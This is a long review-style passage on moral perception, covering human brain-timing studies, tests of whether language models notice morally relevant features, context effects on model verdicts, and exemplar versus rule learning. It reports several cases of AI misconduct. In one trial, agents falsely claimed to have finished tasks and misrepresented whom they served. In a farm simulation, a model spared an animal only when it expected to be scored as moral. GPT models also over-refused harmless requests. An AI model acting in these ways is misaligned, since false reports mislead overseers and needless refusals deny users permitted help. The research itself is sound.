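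Priming seems sufficient to explain the basic effect, though nobody has shown that it is the whole explanation. Gantman and Van Bavel say that their method can't fully separate detecting a word from having it more readily available in memory. The difference matters for Vance and Werner's theory, which is about perceptual attention. It also affects what the experiment shows about moral character. If the cause is priming, a person recognises "guilt" more easily because she has just read "innocent", and so would somebody who didn't care about guilt or innocence.

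### Timing the response in the brain

In 2020 Gantman, Van Bavel and three colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to record people's brain activity during the word task. People again identified moral words more often than other words. Brain activity began to differ between words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after the letters appeared, and between moral words and other words about 100 milliseconds after that. Differences in how arousing the words were did not explain the result.

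The researchers took this to mean that moral content gets priority after the brain first encodes what the eyes see, but before later memory processes and preparation to act. This counts against the idea that moral meaning changes the earliest stage of vision. But it doesn't rule out a role for memory, because a reader has to start retrieving a word's meaning before she can tell that the word is moral.

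Other studies have found earlier responses. *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* (2017) describes an experiment in which people decided whom to rescue after an earthquake. At around 200 milliseconds, their brains responded more strongly to a choice between two relatives than to one between two strangers. In another experiment, the response at this point was larger for more unpleasant dilemmas, and its size correlated with how unpleasant people found the decision. This response looks emotional, and a person may feel distress at a choice before registering what is morally at stake. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) also reports a larger response to morally charged words at around 200 milliseconds, and attributes it to attention.

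The figure is somewhat later for whole sentences. In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (2026), people read short texts containing a word that made the text describe something immoral, a word that made no sense, or an ordinary word. The response to immoral words began at around 300 milliseconds, earlier than the response to senseless ones, so readers weren't simply reacting to immoral words as they would to any word that didn't fit.

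It is less clear whether these responses happen regardless of what a person is trying to do. One group of researchers found that people reading about transgressions such as adultery showed a larger brain response to immoral scenarios than to moral ones, even though nobody had asked them to judge anything. But in a later paper from the same group, *Task-dependent evaluative processing of moral and emotional content during comprehension*, Kunkel, Filik and colleagues (2018) report that such responses depend on the reader's task.

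In *Automatic detection of moral information*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with pictures. They relied on the brain's response to a break in a visual pattern, which occurs even when the person is attending to something else. They chose 12 pictures of people caring for others and 12 of people harming others. In half of the sequences, caring pictures were common (60 per block) and harmful ones were rare (15 per block). In the other half, the proportions were reversed.

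In one part of the experiment, the pictures were irrelevant to the task, and participants pressed a button whenever a small cross in the middle of the screen changed shape. In the other part, they watched the pictures for a house or a forest. Nobody asked them to think about morality in either part.

Sun and colleagues compared the brain's responses to the same harmful pictures when they were rare and when they were common. Using identical pictures rules out differences in colour or layout as an explanation. Between 100 and 250 milliseconds, harmful pictures produced an average of 5.35 microvolts when rare and 4.87 when common. Caring pictures produced 5.05 microvolts in both cases. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, both kinds produced a larger response when rare. These results did not differ detectably between the two tasks.

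The study analysed only 20 participants, all with a Chinese cultural background, while most of the pictures showed Western scenes. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect of the task, so the absence of a difference is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter. The cross was also in the middle of the picture, so people who were supposed to be ignoring the pictures were looking straight at them. The researchers chose which electrodes and time periods to analyse partly by looking at where the response appeared in their averaged data, which tends to make effects look larger than they are.

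A more basic problem is that harmful pictures are also unpleasant and threatening. People rated the two kinds of picture as about equally arousing, but the study had no set of unpleasant pictures that weren't immoral. Pictures of a snarling dog or a flooded house might have produced the same early response, and Sun and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They also didn't check systematically whether participants had noticed the moral content, and they caution that detecting a change from one kind of picture to another isn't the same as making a moral judgement.

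### Why an automatic response may still be mistaken

Experiments have fairly well established that people respond differently to morally charged words and pictures within about a third of a second, often without being asked for a moral judgement. More than one laboratory has found the advantage for moral words. It remains uncertain whether people are responding to morality itself, because the picture experiments haven't separated it from threat and priming may explain much of the effect in the word experiments. The timing also doesn't settle the dispute between Werner and Väyrynen, since Norma's practised inference might take a third of a second too.

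Even if people register moral content this quickly, they may register it wrongly. Researchers recorded people's brain activity as they viewed harmful and neutral actions. Responses to the two kinds of action differed after roughly 170 to 250 milliseconds, but responses to intentional and accidental harm differed only after about 400. Seeing someone slam a car door on a friend's fingers on purpose would presumably set off much the same response at first as seeing someone do it by mistake, though we blame the two people very differently.

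Learning can also attach the response to the wrong things. In the experiment with two competing pictures, the faces were neutral and only the gossip about them was bad. The faces would surely have stayed in view just as long if the gossip had been a lie. Väyrynen discusses people who still feel disgust at the sight of homosexual affection long after deciding that it isn't immoral. Their disgust is immediate and hard to stop.

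Sometimes the person lacks a fact that they could not learn by looking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sees a father hug his child and then learns that the father has a criminal record of incest. A defender of moral perception can accept that the first impression was unreliable. They can say that the hug still looks good but that this no longer justifies believing it is good, or that the new knowledge makes the hug look bad.

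An automatic response can also fail to occur. The early response in Sun's experiment appeared only for pictures of harm, and the harm was obvious enough that people rated it about 7 out of 9. A hand over a wine glass isn't threatening or even unpleasant, so someone could respond to a burning cat within a fifth of a second and still fill the glass.

None of these experiments measured how accurately people identify morally relevant features. The researchers chose the moral words and pictures beforehand and tested whether people responded to them differently. To measure accuracy, they would need to show people scenes in which some features matter morally and others only appear to, then count both the features people miss and the ones they wrongly pick out.

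## Do language models pick out what is morally relevant?

Researchers can test a language model's accuracy directly by describing a situation and asking the model which features matter morally. One laboratory did this twice and got conflicting results. In 2025 several models did worse than ordinary people, but in 2026 newer models seemed to have hardly any trouble. The way the researchers wrote the descriptions may partly explain the difference.

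### What a tidy description gives away

Suppose a researcher turns the dinner party into a test case. "Anna is giving up alcohol. She covers her glass, but her host pours her wine and mocks her for leaving it. Did he act wrongly?" Almost any model will say yes and explain why. But the researcher has already noticed what matters, and mentions that Anna covers her glass only because they knew it was relevant.

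The host had no such help at the table. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways writers give it. Writers keep only details that are unmistakably important, leave out eye-catching trivia such as the weather or the decor, use loaded words like "mocks", and present the case as a problem that calls for a judgement. Readers also assume that whatever a writer mentions is relevant.

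Most moral tests give language models the morally relevant features instead of making the models find them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Almost all used cases with the relevant features already picked out, and only one made models search for them in a raw stream of information. A third of the papers examined moral sensitivity, but some of these did so only indirectly, by changing a case and checking whether the model's answer changed.

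### Finding the features in a cluttered case

In the 2025 study, Kilov and colleagues gave the same cases to 22 ordinary people and six models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each person and model had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task.

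On 12 standard vignettes, the judges rated four of the six models above people at identifying the relevant features. The results imply that a judge would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time, and Claude's about 53%. No model did worse than people on any task, even though the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case and used each model's first answer.

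In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from 12 unpublished stories and add irrelevant detail. Professional philosophers and a new group of ordinary people answered. This time three models did worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. Judges would prefer Claude's answer to an ordinary person's only about 41% of the time, Gemini's 45% and DeepSeek's 47%. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features, but no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. Someone who agrees with Blum would expect this pattern, in which the reasoning is sound but starts from the wrong features.

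Twelve cases is a small sample, though, and other things changed besides the clutter. The stories were new, so the models could not have memorised them. The human answers also came from different people, and since the researchers scored models relative to those answers, better human answers would have made the models look worse. The judges rated the philosophers no higher than anyone else. Philosophical training may not help people notice what is morally relevant, or the judges may have failed to recognise better answers. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar now says the dataset was too small and that an answer's length and style often sway human raters.

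Kilov and colleagues (2026) therefore used no human judges. They reasoned that a model with moral sensitivity should name the same morally relevant features whether or not a case contains irrelevant material. They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of short cases and kept 1,000, about matters such as harm, cheating and betrayal, in settings from the family to society. They then added an unrelated pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or someone else's chat history. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of every version.

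The researchers compared the lists with a program that turns text into numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and averaged the similarities, with 1 as the maximum. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model fell to about that lower range under several kinds of noise, so the method can detect a bad failure. Noise often changed how many features the eight models listed, but the features still seemed to be about the same things.

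This is good evidence that the noise didn't badly disrupt the models' answers, but the method could easily miss a smaller and more important failure. Suppose a model lists ten features of the original dinner but only nine of them in the cluttered version, leaving out the hand over the glass. The nine score 1 each, and the tenth scores perhaps 0.6 against its nearest substitute. The average drops by only 0.04, while most of the models had at least 0.2 to spare. The researchers also pooled three answers from each model, so a feature that appeared in only one of them counted as named. They point out, too, that a model that gave the same generic list for every version would get a perfect score without being sensitive to anything.

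The two studies used different models and measures, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. The wording of the cases may matter as much. The 2025 researchers removed loaded language from their stories. The 2026 researchers selected cases with a dictionary that scores words for moral content, and favoured the clearest examples. The irrelevant details they added diluted the loaded words but didn't necessarily remove them. People spot moral words slightly more easily than other words when the words are flashed briefly, and a model can probably find "betrayed" in a long paragraph more easily than a gesture such as a hand over a glass. Testing the newer models on the 2025 stories would help separate these explanations.

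Lazar writes that moral sensitivity in written vignettes "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may be too weak. The two studies don't support his further claim that models outperform humans, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant features. Models did better than people only on the standard vignettes, which the philosophers didn't answer, and the 2026 study had no human comparison group.

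### Verdicts that change while the stated values don't

The unrelated stories in the 2026 study came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which had reported much larger effects. The researchers assembled 30 stories and 30 pictures, a third of them unpleasant, a third neutral and a third pleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man at a railway station grabs your sleeve. In a neutral one, you brush out your hair after a party. They tested the stories on GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters each.

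Some of the choices were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The small Llama model gave the moral option a probability of 96% without a story, 75% after a neutral story and 66% after an unpleasant one, so most of the drop came from adding an unrelated story, whatever its tone. GPT-4.1's probability fell only from 100% to 98.6%.

The effects were larger when models judged other people's behaviour. The probability that GPT-4.1 would call an action wrong rose from 55% to 87% after an unpleasant story, but only to 61% after a neutral one. So the problem isn't confined to tiny models, and size doesn't reliably protect against it. Larger Qwen models were generally steadier on the easy choices, but an unpleasant story lowered the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's score by 11 percentage points and the 4-billion one's by only 2.

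Shaw and colleagues also used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The stories changed the models' verdicts here too, though in no consistent direction, but the values the models cited in their reasons hardly changed. This may explain why the same stories had so little effect in the 2026 study by Kilov and colleagues, which asked models for features rather than verdicts. Irrelevant material may affect a model's verdict more than which features it names. The evidence is fairly rough, because the program that identified the values sorted them into only five broad categories.

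The wording of the task may also have contributed. The prompts presented the story as something that had happened to "you" and then asked for a choice or a judgement "later". A model could reasonably treat "you" as a character and predict how someone in a bad mood would answer. One Qwen model wrote that the user might be in a bad mood after an experience with a messy roommate. An assistant shouldn't reason like this about a moral choice, but a model that does may still have identified what was morally relevant. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

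Shaw and colleagues did not test people on the same material. They cite older experiments in which lawnmower noise made people less helpful and pleasant smells made them more helpful, but we can't tell from those experiments whether people would have been steadier than GPT-4.1.

### Screams, consequences and relatives

Context sometimes ought to change a person's judgement. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. For the hostage dilemma, one variation adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and the third makes the hostages your family.

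Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more likely to break the rule. Open-weight models shifted by an average of about 11 percentage points when the dilemma spelled out consequences, 6 when it described suffering and 5 when it involved someone close. The figures for closed models were 9, 8 and 6. Models that mostly kept to the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

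The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw one version of each dilemma. Their answers shifted most for relationships (12 points), then for suffering (10.5) and consequences (8). These estimates are too uncertain to establish that order, since the 95% interval runs from 5 to 19 points for relationships and from 4 to 13 for consequences. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that people and models respond most to different things. The instructions also told people to follow their gut feeling, which may have reduced the effect of consequences.

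A model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding to the same changes. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, on 13 of the 20 original dilemmas. OpenHermes, a small model, agreed on only 7, but the changes in consequences and suffering that shifted people's judgments most also tended to shift its judgments most. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and only 6 of the 66 correlations did. So there is little evidence that most of these models respond to context as people do.

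A shift in a model's answer shows that it responded to the change, but not that it should have. Preventing further deaths is clearly a reason to act, but people disagree about whether you may break a rule for your brother that you wouldn't break for a stranger. The version with the screams comes closest to testing moral salience alone, because it changes only how vivid the hostages' danger is.

Sauter and Schirmer also changed the size of the shift by intervening inside one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer of a model passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers recorded one layer's numbers at the end of each original dilemma and each variation, and subtracted the original's numbers from the variation's. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had made the model more willing to break the rule. Adding a multiple of this average while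 the model processed new variations increased the shift, and subtracting it reduced the shift. The intervention lowered scores on tests of general ability by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

The result shows that the model's internal numbers carry something that affects its response to context, but that something may not be information about screams or family ties. Because of the weighting, the average may partly represent a general tendency to break rules. Strong subtraction made the model less likely to break the rule than it had been in the original dilemma. If the subtraction had only removed information about the screams, the model should have returned to its original response.

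### Raising a feature unasked

All these tests asked the model to identify moral features or gave it a moral choice. Even John, in Blum's subway example, might have mentioned the woman's heavy bags if someone had asked him what was morally relevant in the carriage. A model working on another task has to raise moral concerns without being asked.

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Its agents make deliveries on a simulated farm, where animals sometimes get in the way of the tractor and avoiding them uses extra fuel. Under a neutral briefing, one model wrote that a pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" and drove on. Under another briefing, the same model also expected to be scored on whether it behaved as a moral agent, and in the same position it used two extra units of fuel to spare the pig. This briefing greatly reduced killing by every model, but only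 when written-out reasoning was switched on. The models reasoned that they would be scored as moral agents and that a moral agent would avoid the pig, rather than treating the pig as important in itself.

The model that drove on had registered the pig, but the pig had little moral salience for it until the briefing mentioned morality. This may be because the model treated the farm as a video game, where running over a pig hurts nobody. Even so, if one line in a briefing makes so much difference, tests that ask about morality probably overestimate how morally a model will act when the subject isn't raised.

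*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents with access to email, chat and files. Several agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, and agents also misrepresented whom they served and what other people knew. Most models could surely explain why a false report matters if asked. The trial shows a gap between good answers and good conduct, but it doesn't establish whether the agents overlooked these facts or disregarded them.

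Lazar suggests a more realistic test. Researchers would collect logs of AI agents' real work in which something morally relevant happened, identify it with human reviewers' help, and see whether a model monitoring the logs also finds it. His laboratory has also labelled 190 first-person video clips, which contain plenty of detail that a writer might have left out, but the laboratory still asks the models for a moral analysis of each clip.

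### Do models miss the cases where their rules apply?

The prediction drawn from Blum is that learners given rules mostly fail by missing the cases where the rules apply. None of these studies tests this directly, because none compares models taught by rules with models taught in other ways. The studies do show what kinds of mistakes current models make.

In the cluttered stories of 2025, models did worse at identifying morally relevant features but not at reasoning from them. This offers some support for the idea that models go wrong by missing what is relevant, but later evidence mostly points the other way. In short texts, newer models name much the same features despite the noise. Shaw's models changed their verdicts while citing the same values, and the model on the farm mentioned the pig before driving over it. In these cases, the problem seems to arise after the model has identified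 the relevant fact.

Models also apply rules where they shouldn't. Lazar and two colleagues asked models to help people get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when doing so would harm nobody. For comparison, they included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Claude and Gemini distinguished them better. Sauter and Schirmer report something similar for dilemmas that contain an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. The added context changed people's answers a lot but hardly changed the models' answers. These models recognised the rule but either missed the facts that should have defeated it or gave them too little weight. McDowell's argument about endless exceptions describes this failure better than Blum's example does.

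The prediction looks mostly wrong for short written cases. It remains open for long tasks, where the relevant fact may be one line among thousands and nobody has asked about it. Researchers could test this by building the shopping agent and recording whether it mentions the recovery meeting before it orders the wine.

### What models share with human attention

People miss things partly because they can attend to only a little at a time, as when the host was telling a story and hardly looked at his guest's hand. A language model's calculations can draw on every word in front of it. But in most language models, each step of the calculation divides a fixed total of influence among the earlier words, so a large number of irrelevant phrases can reduce the influence of a relevant one. The tests described here added at most some details, a story or a chat history, much less than an agent may read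 in a day's work. An agent also has to decide which files to open, and if it never opens the calendar, it will miss the recovery meeting.

Language models have a partial counterpart to emotion. Unpleasant stories made models judge other people's behaviour more harshly, and descriptions of suffering made them more likely to break a rule. Shaw and colleagues cite work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns inside a language model that become active in situations associated with particular emotions. The pattern for desperation may push the model towards unethical actions. This doesn't require the model to feel anything. The counterpart is only partial because an upset person has a racing heart and may stay upset long after forgetting why, whereas a model's reaction to a story normally depends on the story or traces of it remaining in the text.

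Time pressure has no close counterpart in language models. A hurried person stops looking and thinking sooner, but a model ordinarily does about the same amount of calculation for each word whether or not the user is in a rush. A prompt that mentions a deadline might still make it write like a hurried person, because it has learned from what hurried people write. The nearest thing to haste is having to answer without written-out reasoning, and this made little difference to most of the shifts that Sauter and Schirmer measured. With reasoning switched on, the effect of consequences rose from 5.3 to 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and fell more noticeably, from 17.5 to 11.6, for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning made a bigger difference on the simulated farm, but only after the briefing had mentioned morality.

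## How rules and exemplars extend to new cases

A learner that notices what matters in a new case still has to connect it with what it learned before. Suppose a man lies to his sister that he is ill to avoid helping her move house. A learner that knows the rule "deceiving is wrong" can apply it directly, while one that has only met particular cases has to find the ones that resemble this lie.

Psychologists have studied both kinds of learning, mostly by teaching people to sort drawings into invented categories. The drawings have nothing to do with morality, so applying the results to moral cases is an inference. But the research has produced a formula for calculating exactly what a learner relying on stored cases would do.

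### Comparing a new case with stored ones

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new item by recalling stored items like it, without using any summary of the category. In their model, the similarity between two items is a product. Each feature on which the items match contributes a 1. Each mismatch contributes a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller if the difference matters more. The chance that someone puts the new item in a category is its total similarity to the stored members of that category, divided by its total similarity to everything stored. For a moral verdict, this gives

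chance of "wrong" = W / (W + P)

where W is the new case's total similarity to cases stored as wrong, and P is its total similarity to cases stored as permissible. In the version that Nosofsky (1988) uses in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, a case that the learner has met twice counts twice.

Because the model multiplies similarities across features, one important mismatch can cancel any number of matches. Medin and Schaffer give the example of mannequins, which resemble people in many ways, but we don't mistake them for people. One close match also counts for more than two moderate ones. If every mismatch contributes a factor of 0.3, a stored item that differs on one feature and another that differs on three have a total similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. Two items that each differ on two features have a total of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.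 A prototype model that adds up the features separately treats these two pairs alike. In four experiments with geometric shapes and simple faces, people's answers fitted Medin and Schaffer's model better.

To apply the formula to the man's lie, we can score each case 1 or 0 on three features: whether somebody deceives, whether it happens at work, and whether money is involved. Suppose the learner has stored two cases as wrong, a dealer who wound back a car's mileage before selling it and a consultant who billed for hours she hadn't worked. Both are (1,1,1). It has stored two others as permissible, a walk with a friend (0,0,0) and an agreement between neighbours to split the cost of a fence (0,0,1). The lie to the sister is (1,0,0).

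| Stored case | Verdict | Similarity if every mismatch counts 0.3 | Similarity if deception counts 0.05 and the others 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), twice | wrong | 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 |
| (0,0,0) | permissible | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| (0,0,1) | permissible | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Chance of "wrong" | | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.39) ≈ 0.32 | 1.28 / 1.37 ≈ 0.93 |

If all three features matter equally, the learner probably won't call the lie wrong. If deception stands out and the setting hardly matters, it will almost certainly call the lie wrong. Under the rule "deceiving is wrong", the probability of calling it wrong is 1. The learner has the same four cases in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from what is salient to it.

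An attention weight measures how much a difference on one feature counts. Nosofsky adds up the weighted differences between two cases to get a distance d, and sets their similarity to e^(−d). If a mismatch on a feature multiplies similarity by 0.3, that feature has a weight of about 1.2. A multiplier of 0.05 corresponds to a weight of 3.0, and a multiplier of 0.8 to a weight of 0.22.

The learner can't work out from the stored cases which weights to use. Both wrong cases involve deception and happen at work, and neither permissible case has either feature, so the two features predict the verdicts equally well. A learner who concluded that only conduct at work can be wrong would still judge all four cases correctly. Kagan made much the same point about philosophers who argue from cases.

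Adding cases of the same kind does little to make up for poorly chosen weights. With every mismatch at 0.3, the learner would need 62 workplace frauds to be as sure that the lie is wrong as it is with two frauds when deception stands out. Adding a different kind of case helps more. If the learner also stores as wrong an employee's lie to a colleague about why he missed a meeting (1,1,0), its chance of judging the original lie wrong rises from 0.32 to 0.55. It would take four more frauds to do as well. More frauds do slowly raise that chance for this learner, but they would lower it for a learner that follows the size principle, which would take a long run of frauds as evidence that the rule covers only fraud.

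Changing the weights won't help a learner that doesn't notice the deception. If it thinks the man really is ill, it will treat the case as (0,0,0) and give "wrong" a probability of about 0.04 with the first set of weights and 0.03 with the second. The rule fails too, as the dinner host's did.

The three features also miss some differences between cases. A surprise party involves deception, doesn't happen at work and needn't involve money, so it is also (1,0,0), and both the formula and the rule have to treat it like the lie to the sister. To tell them apart, either learner needs another feature, such as whether the deceived person will be glad about it afterwards.

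### Can we tell the two kinds of learner apart?

A learner that stores only individual cases can classify as Churchland's prototypes predict, so people who classify this way may have no prototypes. In one experiment that Nosofsky reanalysed, people learned to sort descriptions of club members by age, education and marital status. They were then most confident about which club the most typical descriptions belonged to, although they had never seen those descriptions. They were most confident of recognising the ones they had seen often. Other researchers took this as a sign that people store both a summary and the cases. Nosofsky reproduced both patterns with a model that stored only the cases and treated every mismatch between descriptions as equal.

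Comparison with stored cases can also give the same results as a rule. If a mismatch on deception multiplies similarity by 0 and the other mismatches multiply it by 1, the formula gives a chance of exactly 1, as the rule does. Nosofsky and Johansen explain a range of rule-like and prototype-like results this way, by supposing that people's attention shifts between features. With that assumption, exemplar models can fit almost anything after the fact, so they make firm predictions about a new moral case only if we know beforehand what is salient to the learner.

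Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, argue that rule learners and exemplar learners still differ in how they use what they have stored. A rule learner matches a new case strictly against something more abstract, so the match either holds or fails, while an exemplar learner matches it partially against something equally specific. They also distinguish following a rule from merely behaving as one describes. A dog that growls at men in hats, for example, behaves as a rule describes but isn't following one.

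### Stored cases sway people who know the rule

In 1991 Allen and Brooks gave people a rule that always worked and tested whether earlier cases still affected them. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006) describe the experiment in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*. People sorted drawings of imaginary animals into "Builders" and "Diggers". An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. After practising on eight animals, people saw eight new ones, each matching a practice animal except for its spots.

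One practice animal had six legs, a round body and no spots, so it was a Digger. Its new twin was the same except that it had spots, which made it a Builder that looked like a Digger. People were slower or less accurate with new animals like this one than with new animals in the same category as their twins. The rule gave the right answer for both kinds, so the practice animals seemed to be interfering with people's judgments.

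Thibaut and Gelaes thought there might be a more mundane explanation. The rule mentioned spots last. When a new animal stayed in its twin's category, its first two features always agreed, so people could classify it without checking for spots. When it changed category, the first two features always disagreed, so they had to check the third. The group that stayed in the same category also included all the easiest animals, which had every feature typical of their category. When Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both problems, 24 students showed no effect of the old cases.

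The effect returned when the new animals looked more like their twins. It also appeared when the drawings showed the features separately instead of joined into an animal. Stored cases can therefore influence people who know the rule, but probably only when the new case closely matches an old one.

Even so, attending to resemblance was reasonable in this task. Hahn and Chater point out that a rule that requires two features out of three works much like a prototype, so animals that look like Builders often are Builders. Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) removed this reason for relying on resemblance in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*. In two of their experiments, an item belonged to the category only if it had an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. New items resembled the examples only in features irrelevant to the rule, so resemblance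 did not help to classify them.

People made mistakes on only 5 to 9% of items, so they were clearly using the rule, but they were still quicker to accept a correct item if it resembled the examples. Telling them after each answer whether they were right didn't remove the effect. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, compared people with a computer model that could use either the rule or the examples and relied on whichever had worked better. With feedback, the model learned to ignore the examples, but people didn't. Hahn and colleagues concluded that the influence of similar cases is not under conscious control.

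The influence of remembered cases is mostly small, and someone who takes a moment longer to reach the right answer has done nothing wrong. But these experiments required little judgement, since anyone can see whether a drawing has a cross in the centre. A remembered case might have much more influence when people must judge whether a man deceives his sister by leaving something out, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

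### Going beyond the stored cases

People also apply rules to cases far from any they have seen. In 1998 Erickson and Kruschke taught people categories that followed a rule with a few exceptions. According to Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008), in *Rule-based extrapolation*, people extended the rule to new items even when the most similar item they knew was an exception.

A moral version might involve someone who knows that deceiving people is wrong, except for surprise parties. A friend invites her to a birthday dinner that turns out to be a timeshare sales pitch, with balloons and a cake. A learner that weighted every feature equally would find this most similar to a surprise party and approve. If people treat moral exceptions as they treat exceptions in the laboratory, she will disapprove.

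Denton and colleagues regard this result as a continuing challenge for exemplar models, although defenders of those models can again appeal to attention. The result is compatible with what Thibaut and Gelaes found. A stored case may interfere with a rule when the new case is nearly identical to it, while the rule may take over when even the most similar stored case is noticeably different.

The same ability appears in tasks with numbers. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) taught people which length of one bar went with each length of another. The relation between the two lengths was a straight line or a curve. When people then saw bars of lengths they hadn't practised on, they extrapolated well beyond their training. If they had only recalled the nearest practice bar, they would have given the same answer for every bar longer than the longest one they had practised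 on.

Whether a learner looks for such a pattern depends partly on what it does with the examples. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo asked people to study pictures of two types of robot. Body shape was easy to see and usually predicted a robot's type. The shape of the feet always predicted it, but this was hard to spot because no two robots had quite the same feet. Some people explained why each robot might be of its type, while others described the robots. Those who explained were more likely to discover the pattern in the feet and to use it to classify new robots.

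Williams and Lombrozo think that explaining makes people look for patterns that cover as many cases as possible. In terms of exemplar models, explaining shifts weight from the obvious feature to the one that fits every case. But in later experiments with Bob Rehder, they found that explaining made people worse at learning categories whose patterns had exceptions, because people kept looking for a pattern that covered everything. If McDowell is right that moral rules have endless exceptions, a learner that keeps asking why may rely too heavily on the first good explanation it finds.

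This research suggests that giving a reason with a demonstration might help a language model extend it to new cases. Suppose a demonstration shows a menu without wine and says that the user has stopped drinking. The reason could make the user's drinking more salient than the recipe, and the model would then be more likely to stop and check when the same concern came up in a shopping order. This prediction is inferred from research on people, and it assumes that reading a reason affects a model the way producing one affects a person, because Williams and Lombrozo's participants had to produce their own reasons.

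### A small network that learned moral cases

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained an artificial neural network to judge whether cases of killing and letting die were acceptable. Each case included who did what to whom and a motive or consequence, such as self-defence or making money. The network learned from example cases, without being given any principles, and then classified cases it hadn't seen.

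Dancy suggested that networks might show how people can learn morality without principles. Guarini's network gave this idea some support, since it could classify new cases reasonably well. But Guarini argued that people also reclassify cases, and that principles explain this better. Someone who approves of one killing and condemns another may realise that the two hardly differ, and change her mind about one of them. To do that, she has to ask which differences matter, and her answer will apply to other cases too.

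That seems right about people, though a third case might also change a person's mind. A more serious limitation is that Guarini chose the few features the network received, and motive was one of them, so the network couldn't overlook it. The network is therefore evidence about how a learner might extend verdicts to new combinations of familiar features, but not about whether it would notice those features among distracting details.

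### Testing whether networks use rules or exemplars

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted the psychologists' methods to neural networks. In their simplest illustration, a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", and then has to name a green circle. A rule-based learner should say "dax" because colour decides the label, and an exemplar-based learner should say it because the circle is more similar to the green diamond than to the purple one.

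Now the learner also sees a purple circle with the label "fep". This shouldn't affect a learner who has the rule, since it is one more purple fep. But it makes an exemplar learner less accurate, even though the example is correct and consistent with the earlier ones, because the green circle resembles the purple circle in shape as much as it resembles the green diamond in colour. On Medin and Schaffer's formula, with every mismatch at 0.3 and each example stored once, the chance that the exemplar learner calls the green circle "dax" falls from 0.77 to 0.43.

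Dasgupta and colleagues found the same thing in networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A network trained only on reviews without the word "film" correctly classified 84% of reviews of one sentiment that did contain it. When the training data also included reviews of the opposite sentiment that contained "film", the figure fell to 30.1%, worse than guessing. The network had learned to treat "film" as a sign of the opposite sentiment, partly because a single word is easier to learn than the tone of a review.

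A similar problem arose with photographs of celebrities. A network learning to tell men from women correctly identified about 60% of blond men when its training data included blond women but no blond men, and 75% when the researchers removed the blond women. In a wider test on six pairs of features, they also tried a different mixture of photographs with the same overall correlation between the two features. This didn't cause the same drop in accuracy, so the problem came from which combinations the networks had seen rather than the overall correlation.

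This complicates the advice to train on a wide variety of cases. Suppose a developer trains a model not to help deceive customers, and adds thousands of harmless conversations between friends and relatives. The data are now more varied, but every private case is permissible. A model that relies on exemplars could become more willing to help the man lie to his sister. To prevent this, the developer would also need to include examples of private deception. Dasgupta and colleagues studied reviews and faces, so extending their findings to moral cases is an inference.

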